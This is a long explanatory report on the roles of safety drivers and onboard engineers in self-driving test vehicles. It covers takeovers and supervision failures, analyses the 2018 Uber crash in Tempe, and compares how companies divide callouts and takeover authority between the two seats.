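# Onboard engineers in self-driving test vehicles: diagnosing takeovers and keeping the safety driver attentive

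## The people in a test vehicle and what they do

Companies that develop self-driving cars and trucks test them on public roads. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road while the vehicle drives itself, and takes control when something goes wrong. In many test vehicles a second person, the onboard engineer, sits alongside, monitors the software and records events for the developers. These jobs last until the company judges that its system can drive alone. For example, GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Nuro removed the safety driver from the Lucid robotaxis that it and Uber are testing in the San Francisco Bay Area.

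The crew supervises an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is engaged. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules that the state adopted in April 2026, lists the parts of that task: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The task does not include choosing the destination or the route. Driver-assistance features such as lane keeping are not automated driving systems under this definition, because they always leave part of the driving to a human.

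The operators in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an account of the robotaxi company Waymo's testing, monitor the self-driving system and stand ready to take over at any time. While supervising, they do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls.

A self-driving system under test makes mistakes, some of them violent. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) cites federal workplace-safety data showing at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and its competitor Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Zoox drivers said that the system braked hard when it wrongly detected something on the road, and that the whole system occasionally shut down at speed. Hard braking can also injure a driver when it is justified. One Waymo vehicle braked for children in its path, and its test driver needed 175 days off work. *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles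 Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) points out that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, entered new cities and drove more test miles. The rise alone therefore does not show that the vehicles got worse.

### What happens in a takeover

A takeover is the moment the safety driver takes control from the system. The system can prompt one by alerting the driver when it detects a fault or a situation it cannot handle. It may also make a mistake without detecting a problem, in which case the driver has to notice without an alert. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman defines a supervisor by the duty to step in even when the vehicle gives no alert.

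Suppose a test car approaches a parked van whose door is swinging open, and the car does not slow down. The safety driver sees the door, decides the car should have reacted by now, and brakes or steers. The safety driver then drives manually. Somebody records what happened, and the crew can engage the system again once the road is clear.

The whole sequence may take a few seconds, so safety drivers sit ready to take over. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, a late-2018 article, describes fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. It also reports a "no heroes" policy at Argo AI, which was then developing self-driving technology for Ford. Argo wanted its drivers to take control early rather than let the car get too close to trouble.

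Early takeovers are safer, but they leave developers with less information, because nobody in the vehicle can be sure what the system would have done a second later. According to the Waymo account, what happens with an operator on board may differ from what the same vehicle would have done without one. Developers try to find out through resimulation, which means running software on the recorded scene to see what it would have done if the driver had not intervened, or what a newer version would do.

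Many takeovers happen for reasons other than danger. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) sorts them by how they start (automated, manual or planned) and cites an analysis of California reports in which humans initiated 25 percent of the sampled cases. That figure may be unreliable because, before 2018, some companies did not clearly tell the state who or what had started each takeover.

Regulators call these events "disengagements", but the word has more than one meaning. California long defined it as switching off the automation because of a technical failure or because safety required it. People in the industry commonly use it for any switch to manual driving, even for a rest break, so the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), an industry group's guide, avoids the word. At Waymo, only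 a tiny fraction of disengagements were for safety reasons. California has since dropped the old count. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says that companies overreported routine deactivations, and it supports a narrower report covering cases where a test driver took over because a failure affected the system's driving. Comparing takeover figures across years or companies therefore requires knowing which events they cover.

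### Logs and tags

Two kinds of record remain after a takeover, the log and tags. The log is the automated driving system's sensor data, internal states and commands, recorded continuously whether or not anything goes wrong. A tag is a time-stamped note that someone in the vehicle makes to mark an event so it can be found and reviewed later.

*Developing IncidentUI* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes a student project at the chip maker Nvidia that rebuilt the tablet application the "co-pilot" of a test car used to tag events. When the car made an unexpected manoeuvre, the co-pilot pressed a green button on the dashboard and a short survey opened. A survey also opened whenever the automation disengaged. The co-pilot entered the reason and rated the discomfort along two axes, back-and-forth and sideways, while the car stored its sensor data separately. Nvidia's developers used the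 entries to improve how the software perceives, maps and plans. The car ran a "Level 2+" system, which is advanced driver assistance and not an automated driving system in California's sense, but tests of automated driving systems follow the same routine, in which the car records everything and a person marks the important moments and adds a reason.

### Why watching is hard

Eran Sandhaus, a former vice president at the automotive supplier Aptiv, said in a 2018 article carried by Claims Journal, "It's actually really boring to drive a vehicle that you're not driving." Researchers distinguish several ways supervision goes wrong, and boredom contributes to more than one.

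Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. For example, a motorist whose satnav has been right for a year might stop reading road signs and miss one announcing a closed bridge. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviews evidence of complacency from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, but none from test crews. The pattern is still a problem for test crews because people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so each improvement in the software makes it harder to supervise. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium also warns its members about this problem.

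Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. For example, someone waiting at a window for a delivery van might check every vehicle for the first ten minutes but miss the van an hour later. Passive fatigue is tiredness from monotonous monitoring with little to do, such as a driver might feel when using cruise control on a long, straight, empty motorway. It differs from the mental fatigue of an exam or a tax return, which comes from concentrating too hard.

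These problems can occur together or separately. Complacency grows out of trust, which carries over from one shift to the next, so even a rested driver can be complacent within minutes of setting off, and rest breaks alone are not enough. The NTSB ruled out fatigue but found complacency in the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

### The two seats

SAE International, which writes many of the car industry's engineering standards, calls the safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". Its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers how to train these drivers and conduct road tests. California's rules require a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, hold the right class of licence, watch both the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium gives the driver a single responsibility,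 operating the vehicle safely, and divides it into anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle if one occurs.

The onboard engineer's work varies more. At the truck developer TuSimple, according to Advanced Fleet Management Consulting, the driver watched the surroundings through the windows and mirrors while a "software tech" in the right-hand seat watched a computer-generated picture of the same scene on a laptop. The two talked constantly, and part of the driver's job was to check that the picture matched the real surroundings. Uber's "event tagger" also used a laptop to follow the vehicle's path and note anything unexpected that the system did or encountered.

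Job titles don't reliably show which crew member does what. GM Authority (2018) reports that GM Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, put two "AVTs" in every car, and Uber later called both of its crew members "mission specialists".

| Organisation | Driver's seat | Second seat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, before autumn 2017 | Vehicle operator | Event tagger | NTSB |
| Uber, from December 2018 | Mission specialist | Mission specialist | NTSB |
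| GM Cruise, 2018 | AVT | AVT | GM Authority |
| Nvidia, 2020 | Pilot | Co-pilot | Mehta and colleagues |
| TuSimple | Driver | Software tech | Advanced Fleet Management Consulting |
| Industry guidance, 2019 | In-vehicle fallback test driver | Co-driver, assistant driver, technician or engineer | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium |

Axios found in 2018 that pilots and co-pilots also swapped jobs frequently. "Onboard engineer" therefore refers to the job a person is doing on a given stretch of road. It covers all the titles in the second-seat column, whether or not the person trained as an engineer.

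### Two reasons for a second person

One reason companies pay for an onboard engineer as well as a safety driver is to learn why a takeover happened. After a takeover, the safety driver may still be dealing with traffic, while the engineer has a screen that shows what the software detected and planned to do, and has hands free to write it down.

The other reason for a second person is to keep the supervision reliable. In the NTSB's view, a second operator can detect hazards and act on them, and also reminds the driver of their duties. A second person also reduces the driver's workload, because an operator who rides alone and has to make tags must occasionally look away from the road. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium similarly recommends at least two people on board in early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while someone else keeps track of the systems.

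Taking notes and watching the road are separate reasons to have a second person in the vehicle, and a crew can do one well while neglecting the other. An engineer who spends the trip looking at a laptop may produce excellent tags but miss a pedestrian, while a colleague without a laptop might watch the road well but learn nothing about the software. Better tagging tools reduce the need for a second person to take notes. They don't replace a second observer, though they make note-taking a little less distracting for a driver working alone.

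There is little doubt that someone with a screen and free hands can take notes, but the claim that a second person makes supervision safer rests, in these two sources, on the judgement of crash investigators and an industry group. Neither ran an experiment on it. There are also reasons to doubt the claim, since conversation can distract and people who share a responsibility tend to put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

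By 2018, test vehicles commonly carried two people. In March of that year, Claims Journal reported that most companies, including Zoox and Argo AI, never sent out a test car with fewer than two people, one ready to take over the driving and another monitoring the code. Richard Wallace of the Center for Automotive Research in Michigan said that two or even three operators were common in more demanding tests, and that using one was "clearly cheaper". By the end of the year, Axios reported that safety drivers typically worked in pairs. But Uber had gone down to one operator in autumn 2017, and Waymo had already begun running some cars in Arizona with no safety driver.

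### Monitors, remote operators and passengers

Several other people can be mistaken for an onboard engineer. One is the lone monitor who rides in the front passenger seat of some robotaxis, with nobody behind the wheel. The monitor sits in the engineer's seat, but the job is closer to the safety driver's because the monitor has no colleague to support and must notice trouble alone, usually without a steering wheel or pedals within reach. Under California's definitions, the monitor is not a test driver, because a driver's seat must be a place from which someone can drive. The label "safety monitor" is ambiguous, since a proposed Minneapolis ordinance would use it for paid staff in the driver's seat (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*).

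Remote operators are not in the vehicle, and California distinguishes two kinds. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice, or sets it a new goal, when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a data link. In Koopman's scheme, the typical remote assistant is a "decider", who responds when the system requests help and, unlike a safety driver, does not have to watch continuously.

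Cars driven remotely can also need a safety driver. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers about 14,300 kilometres in Las Vegas, driven by a person elsewhere while a safety driver on board could override with the pedals or the steering wheel. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because the remote driver had reacted wrongly or not at all, which is roughly once every 78 kilometres.

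An ordinary passenger has no part in operating the vehicle beyond summoning it or entering a destination, but does affect whoever sits behind the wheel. RAC Foundation's *How will drivers and passengers interact in future automated vehicles?* (2024) summarises a University of Nottingham simulator study of 17 motorists, each with a companion in the front seat. The companions helped keep the motorists awake, but also distracted them more while the automation was driving. Those motorists were free to do other things until the car handed back control, which a safety driver never is. An onboard engineer also works under rules that ordinary passengers don't. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants crews to talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle, and bars both members from using personal devices while the system drives.

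## The Tempe crash and the removal of the second operator

Uber's is the best-documented case of a company removing the second person from its test cars. Its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, cut its crews from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of its cars, with only a safety driver on board, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's report covers the car's data, the video of the driver and the staffing decisions that left her alone in the car.

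### From two operators to one

When the driver in the Tempe crash began her training in July 2017, Uber required two people in a car whenever the automated driving system was engaged, and it trained its operators for both roles. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, from the public file on the crash, lists the duties of each role. The "pilot" watched how the car drove and took over if it made an unsafe manoeuvre. The "co-pilot" identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the operations base.

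Uber later described the second job more narrowly. A spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second operator was there strictly to take notes, and that the person behind the wheel had always been responsible for the vehicle's safety. But Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, said that co-pilots watched the sidewalks for people about to step into traffic. Uber had dismissed Kelley, and he was bitter about it, so his account needs some caution. The list of duties partly supports him because it goes well beyond note-taking, although it doesn't mention looking out for pedestrians.

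Uber merged the two jobs during September and October 2017. It had fitted a tablet that reduced tagging on the move to one or two touches, and it told the NTSB that one person could now both supervise the car and tag events. It also called the merger an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. The spokesperson instead told CityLab that staff could annotate each takeover from the logs after the car returned to base.

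*At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays a New York Times report that Uber removed the second operator despite some employees' safety concerns. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, sent executives an 890-word email about safety, according to Fortune (2018). Miller proposed putting a co-driver back in every vehicle, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports.

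Miller also complained of accidents "nearly every other day". According to the NTSB, Uber's records show 37 crashes and incidents in automated driving between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In most of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and accidents during manual driving. The email is good evidence that a manager close to the testing wanted the second person back, but weaker evidence of how often the cars crashed.

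In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed the merger on complacency among Uber's managers. He wrote that the tests were going so well that the company decided it could do without a dedicated observer. Morris instead describes a programme with deep problems, whose drivers had to take over far more often than its competitors' drivers did. Whichever account is more accurate, Uber was poorly placed to judge the risk of the change. It had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

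### The crash

The test car was a modified Volvo XC90 on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the loop 73 times with the automation engaged. At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk as the car approached at about 45 mph.

The automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system drove the car, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Uber's system was designed to rely on the driver to brake in an emergency like this one. The NTSB points out that removing the second operator therefore mattered more than it would have in a car with other protections.

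A camera facing into the cabin recorded Vasquez throughout the trip, and investigators timed her glances. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 percent of that moving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down there 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

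The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. The NTSB concluded that the operator's phone was there, because video showed her putting it there before she set off and her account streamed a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

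| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds before impact | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 seconds before | The system first detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 seconds before | The car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact |
| About 2 seconds before | Last moment for full braking, by the NTSB's estimate |
| About 1 second before | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds before | The driver starts to steer left |
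| 0.7 seconds after | The driver brakes |

### How much time an attentive driver had

The NTSB calculated how soon an attentive driver would have had to brake to stop in time. It used two starting points because the car was still finishing a curve when the system first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a curve don't usually look far outside their own lane. The driver would have had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of the end of the curve, when the pedestrian would have come into a driver's normal field of view. In those 1.9 seconds, the driver would have had to notice her, decide that the car was not going to react, and press the brake.

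These limits are probably a little too strict. They closely match the time left before impact minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed, so it can start braking later than these limits allow. At the braking rate the NTSB used, the car needed a little over 70 feet to stop from about 45 mph. That left the driver about 170 of the 243 feet to react, or roughly 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve.

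An attentive supervisor may also be slower than an attentive driver. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticises the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people perform much worse when they supervise a self-driving vehicle, and also calls the NTSB's report badly flawed. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. This showed that the view was clear and the lighting good enough, but the officer was looking for a pedestrian, so the test did not measure how quickly someone would react after 19 minutes of watching a car drive itself.

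### Whether a second person would have seen her

The NTSB argued that a second operator could have detected the danger and acted on it. Someone watching the road from the passenger seat would have had much the same view as the driver, and Herzberg was in plain sight for several seconds. Two academics who spoke to CityLab that week also thought a second person mattered. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University called the lack of a second observer a problem, and Christian Gerdes of Stanford always has a second person in the car, even on a test track.

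Uber's second operator might have been looking at the tagging laptop instead of the road, though. The software's output would have been little help, because the system did not predict a collision until just over a second before it happened.

A warning from a second operator would also have taken time. The operator would have had to call out, and Vasquez would then have had to look up, find the pedestrian and brake. The NTSB describes no brake pedal on the passenger's side, only a red knob on the centre console that switched off the automation, which is not the same as braking.

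If a colleague had noticed Herzberg just as the car left the curve and called out within half a second, and Vasquez had taken another second and a half to brake, braking would have started 2 seconds after the curve. That is slightly too late by the NTSB's limit of 1.9 seconds, but in time by the estimate of 2.6 seconds. If the colleague had been looking at the laptop for one more second, the car would probably have hit Herzberg, though perhaps at a lower speed.

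Rajkumar was more optimistic and estimated, within days of the crash and before the NTSB had published its data, that Herzberg might have lived if the driver had seen her even half a second earlier. By the agency's figures, the car could not have fully stopped in time with that extra half second. Braking might still have saved her, because a slower car does less harm and gives a pedestrian more time to get clear.

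Having two people in a test car doesn't always prevent its errors. Morris recalls that Uber's test cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016. Uber first blamed a safety driver, but the automated driving system turned out to be at fault. Uber's policy then was to have two operators in every car. Apparently neither operator stopped the car in time, even though a red light is easier to anticipate than a pedestrian in the middle of a block.

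### A colleague who can see the phone

The NTSB's other safety argument, that a second operator reminds the driver of their duties, fits this crash better. The driver would have found it difficult to watch television for 39 minutes without a person in the next seat noticing. The programme began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so a colleague would have had time to object before then. That could have prevented the crash without anybody having to spot a pedestrian and shout within two seconds.

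Uber had relied on crew members to watch each other. It encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes. Once operators worked alone, nobody else was in the car to see a violation. Supervisors could have caught violations on video from the cabin cameras, but they told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had worked alone since 25 October 2017, had a clean disciplinary record, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of that year.

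Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It fired nine and gave the other nine more training, even though its rules called for dismissal.

The NTSB's main report and operations report don't show how many of the 18 were alone in the car. Neither gives the dates of the individual violations or records whether anyone else was present. The number would be useful because the period includes roughly five months of two-person crews, then the changeover, then about four months of single operators.

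Even with dates, the count would be a poor way to compare solo drivers with two-person crews. Uber usually checked its video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and a driver with a colleague alongside is more likely to be reported than a driver alone. Two-person crews could therefore have had more recorded violations even if they used their phones less. The 18 cases show that Uber knew before the crash that some of its drivers used phones, and there were probably more cases than that. If a colleague was alongside in any of the 18, this did not stop the driver from using a phone.

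Uber's rules may have made it harder for the second person to set an example. Posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe told staff that phones were "not allowed in the left seat", according to the NTSB, but did not mention the right seat.

### The driver's workload

The NTSB's point that a lone operator has the extra work of tagging is a reasonable objection to the merger, but it does not explain this crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet moments before the impact, but the tablet's data show otherwise. She tagged a takeover more than 19 minutes before the crash, engaged the system again, and did not touch the tablet after that, and nothing on its screen required her attention.

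Having too little to do is a more plausible problem. Kelley and another former Uber operator told CityLab that they had worked shifts of eight to ten hours on the same loops, with nobody to talk to. The other operator, whom Uber had dismissed for using his phone, had worked on the loop where the crash happened. He said that an hour or two could pass without a takeover, and that drivers began to think they could take their eyes off the road because the car would react. Both men said that a co-pilot had helped keep them alert.

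Their accounts describe how the job felt to two people, and Vasquez's case matches them only partly. She was already streaming the programme when she reached the public road, so boredom during that drive cannot be why she started it. She may have expected to be bored, or she may have come to trust the car after 73 laps, which would fit the NTSB's finding of complacency.

### Who was held responsible

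The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The removal of the second operator appears in the detailed findings, not as a separate contributing factor. The agency concluded that this decision had taken away a layer of protection and made the weak oversight worse.

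The NTSB made six recommendations, but did not recommend that companies use two operators. It asked Uber to finish setting up a company-wide system for managing safety, and asked Arizona to require developers to provide a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. A company could meet such a requirement with cameras, a second person or both.

In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. Vasquez later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, as Visual Expert reports. The criminal case did not settle whether a second operator would have prevented the death.

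### Back to two operators

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with two people in every car. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The person in the passenger seat tagged events and helped monitor the road and the system. Uber's spokesperson had said that the person in that seat never had a safety role. Both received training in how to communicate while the car drove itself.

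Uber also installed a camera system. When the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. If the Tempe car had had this system, the driver's 26.5-second glance away on the first lap should have set it off more than 20 minutes before the crash. The camera can detect that a driver isn't looking at the road, but it can't point out a pedestrian. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera together began to address the failures of oversight, but it did not assess how much each contributed.

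Results after December 2018 could not separate them either, because Uber changed so much else at the same time. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on, rewrote parts of its own software, shortened drivers' time behind the wheel, and at first tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The crash showed that a driver working alone could ignore the road for long periods without anyone at Uber noticing, and a pedestrian died as a result. But one crash, with no comparison case, is not enough to tell how often a second person would have prevented that, or how many solo drivers stayed attentive on the same loop. The NTSB did not divide the 37 earlier crashes and incidents by crew size or give the distance driven under each arrangement, so its figures cannot show whether the cars crashed more often after Uber removed the second operator.

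## Dividing the work between the driver and the engineer

When Uber went back to two-person crews, it trained both people in how to communicate. Park (2020) interviewed staff at TuSimple and Waymo Via, Waymo's trucking arm, for *Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck*, an article in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. They gave more detail about how crews prepared, what the two people said to each other on the road, and who could end automated driving. Their accounts show what the companies wanted, which may differ from how crews worked day to day.

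### Before the vehicle moves

A Waymo truck crew began the day with a briefing on the work plan and on notes from the previous day. The software technician had flagged moments when the truck did something the driver might not have done, such as changing lanes to pass a vehicle stopped on the shoulder. Engineers reviewed these moments overnight and discussed them with the drivers. If the engineers had changed the software, they told the driver before work began. The driver then inspected the truck and cleaned its sensors while the technician checked the computer systems. The preparations could take several hours.

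The briefing matters because drivers learn what to expect from a vehicle, and a software update can make that knowledge outdated. If last week's version slowed for merging cars and today's holds its speed, a driver who hasn't heard about the change may wait too long to take over.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends a briefing at least once a day on software updates, known limitations, the route, the weather and what to do in an incident. Someone should also check that the crew are rested and fit to work. Any change to the crew, vehicle or trip should restart the preparation, so an engineer who joins at midday needs the briefing too.

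At the truck developer Kodiak AI, engineers flag new code that might affect operations, and the operations team reviews it at the daily briefing. Kodiak also encourages crew members to question the engineer who wrote the code, according to *Building a safety culture*, an undated account by Espinosa, the company's truck operations manager. Torc Robotics, a truck developer owned by Daimler, makes the person in the second seat responsible for confirming that everyone on the crew fully understands the mission, according to *Autonomous Fleet Specialist*, a job listing it had online in 2026. Asking the driver to explain what has changed since yesterday probably tests that understanding better than asking whether there are any questions.

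### Who watches what

On the road, TuSimple's software technician kept "head-down" over the laptop and called out what the system detected and how it was reacting, while the driver looked outside. Jon Rainwater, who trained Waymo's test drivers, told Park that he constantly predicted the truck's next move and compared his prediction with what the technician said the truck would do. The driver therefore checks whether the system has an accurate picture of the road and whether it plans to do something sensible.

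The driver relies on the engineer to describe what is on the screen, because looking at it would mean looking away from the road. Kodiak fits a screen protector to the engineer's display so that the driver can't see it. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and cars, describes a similar arrangement in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022). The co-pilot follows the system's model of the road on a laptop, tells the pilot about anything unusual, and adds notes to the test logs. According to an Aurora document published by the California Transportation Commission, co-pilots alert the driver to system misbehaviour that the driver's own indicators may not show.

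Some companies want the engineer to watch the road as well as the laptop. Kodiak expects its engineer to notice a vehicle ahead that the system has missed and to warn the driver, which means comparing the screen with the view through the windscreen. In Torc's listing, the second person continuously monitors even more: the weather, traffic, road conditions, the vehicle, the safety driver and the software data. Nobody can watch all of these at once, so a company that wants the engineer to watch the road too should specify when, for example before every lane change or merge.

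Torc Robotics protects the safety driver from this kind of overload by allowing them no other role while the vehicle is moving (*Torc Safety Report*, 2024). The second person, whom Torc calls a "safety conductor", communicates with people outside the truck, makes sure someone captures notes and data, and keeps the test within its planned conditions.

### Callouts and mismatches

A callout is a short, agreed phrase that one crew member uses to report something and the other confirms. At TuSimple, the technician might say "left corner pocket" to report a vehicle at the truck's left rear corner, and the driver would check the mirror and confirm it. Park compares the exchange to one on an airliner's flight deck, where one pilot reads out altitude and speed to the pilot who is flying.

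If the engineer calls out a vehicle and the driver sees none in the mirror, the system may have detected something that does not exist or put a real vehicle in the wrong place. Either error can make a truck brake for no reason or refuse a safe lane change. Missing a real vehicle is more dangerous, and the crew is less likely to notice the error because the engineer has nothing on the screen to call out. The engineer may also be silent just because they are busy writing a tag. The driver therefore has to mention important vehicles that the engineer has not called out.

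| On the engineer's screen | In the driver's view | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle at the left rear | Vehicle at the left rear | The system has the position right |
| Vehicle at the left rear | Nothing there | A false detection or a wrong position |
| Nothing | Vehicle at the left rear | A missed vehicle, which the truck could move into |
| Vehicle at the left rear, and a plan to move left | Vehicle at the left rear, closing fast | The system has detected the vehicle but may have misjudged its speed |

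TuSimple required its drivers to speak up when they disagreed with the system's assessment. The crew flagged the disagreement, and the team reviewed it after the trip. A disagreement gives developers something to investigate, but it does not identify the fault by itself, since the driver may have looked a second late or the engineer may have misread the display.

Even when the screen and the road seem to match, the system may be wrong about something the callout did not mention. Uber's system in Tempe, for example, detected Elaine Herzberg without recognising her as a pedestrian. If a crew had confirmed only that something was ahead, the two would have seemed to agree. For anything in or near the vehicle's path, the engineer should also say how the system has classified the object and what it plans to do.

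A safety driver doesn't need to take over every time he disagrees with the software. Rainwater described a car coming up fast behind the truck. The technician followed it on the screen while Rainwater watched it in the mirrors, with his hands loosely on the wheel and a foot over the brake in case it cut in front. His instinct might have been to brake and give the car room, but the test was meant to show how the software would handle it. He said new drivers found it hard to learn how far to let the truck go before intervening.

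Callouts also take time. At 65 mph, a truck travels about 190 feet during a two-second exchange. Callouts work best for keeping track of traffic that is already nearby. When something happens suddenly, the driver should act first and explain afterwards. TuSimple tried to avoid sudden events, and generally stopped testing if people were driving badly around its truck.

### Who may order a takeover

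At TuSimple, the engineer could recommend a takeover, but only the driver could decide whether to take over. Chuck Price, the company's chief product officer and a pilot, borrowed the principle from aviation. He told Park that the person in the right seat must not try to take command or give the driver orders, and that this made the truck safer "because there's no confusion".

Waymo's rule gave the technician more power. According to Rainwater, either person could end automated driving by saying "disengage" if they disagreed with the other or were unhappy with what they saw. The driver then took manual control, so the technician could presumably order a takeover but not carry one out.

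The rules differ only when the engineer wants a takeover and the driver does not. TuSimple's rule makes sense if the driver has the better information. The driver can see the road, feel what the truck is doing, and knows whether someone is close behind. An engineer looking at a screen may be alarmed by an obstacle that does not exist. Taking over abruptly in a bend could also be riskier than leaving the system engaged. The rule also makes clear who is responsible. If either person can order a takeover, a driver who is unsure may wait for the engineer to decide.

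Waymo's rule makes sense if the engineer has the better information. The laptop may show the planned path before the truck starts to follow it, and the engineer can see a software fault before it affects the steering. A driver who has come to trust the system might dismiss a recommendation, or spend a second considering it. An unnecessary takeover usually loses only some test data, while a late one can cause a crash.

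Waymo's rule seems better for urgent problems, as long as the order is a single word and the driver alone decides how to steer and brake. That would keep most of what Price wanted, because the engineer would never tell the driver how to drive. This is a judgement that crash statistics do not settle. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, sorted 1,493 crashes for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by whether a safety driver was present, but did not separate crews of one from crews of two, or crews with different rules on authority.

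At Torc, the safety conductor leads the test, monitors the driver's performance, and can pause or stop the test. The driver remains responsible for the safety of the vehicle and everyone around it. The conductor must therefore notice when the driver is not doing the job properly, a duty that neither TuSimple nor Waymo described to Park and that nobody was in a position to perform in Tempe.

In practice, Torc's crew members often decided together. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Behind the Scenes at Torc Robotics* (2021) describes a ride in which the driver and the conductor talked constantly and settled tricky situations with a quick yes or no. Torc's protocol required a human to take control if a stalled vehicle was in the next lane. When the crew came upon a stalled truck, they compared what they saw, agreed that it was two lanes away, and left the system engaged. Because Torc had set the rule in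 advance, they only had to agree on where the truck was, not on how much risk to accept.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends dividing the work so that each person knows exactly what they are responsible for, because this makes communication easier, avoids duplicated work and clarifies responsibility after an incident. But either person must be free to raise any concern, and both need to speak clearly and without hesitation. The Consortium does not say who may order a takeover, so TuSimple's rule and Waymo's could both meet this advice. A rule that leaves the decision to the driver would fail it if engineers took "only recommends" to mean that they should keep quiet unless they were certain.

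### A scripted lookout

The University of Illinois' *Vehicle Safety Procedures* script the crew's words more tightly. They apply to a small self-driving vehicle that researchers may use only on a closed course, with three people: a safety driver, an experimenter and a lookout who stands outside. When the experimenter is ready, the driver shouts "READY". The lookout checks the area and answers "CLEAR" or "WAIT". The driver waits for "CLEAR" before setting off, and shouts "MOVING" when the vehicle starts.

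During the test, the lookout yells "STOP" whenever they perceive a risk, and the driver must take control. If the driver doesn't hear or there is too little time, the lookout can press an emergency button. The button switches off the computer but does not stop the vehicle, so the driver still has to brake. The university requires open windows so that everyone can hear.

A lookout on foot beside a slow vehicle has a much easier job than an engineer in a truck on a motorway, but road crews could use the same opening exchange before engaging the system. The script has a small inconsistency that anyone writing a similar one should avoid. The driver's instructions give "STOPPED" as the signal that people may approach the vehicle, while the lookout's give "OK". If each has learned only their own instructions, the driver and lookout could be listening for different words.

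### Training the pair

Both truck companies told Park that they rejected 80 to 90 percent of applicants for the driver's job, including people with decades of experience. Waymo started its recruits in cars on a test track, where trainers introduced faults such as a sudden pull to the right. TuSimple also introduced faults on a track, and usually took six months or more to trust a driver to supervise the system from the left seat.

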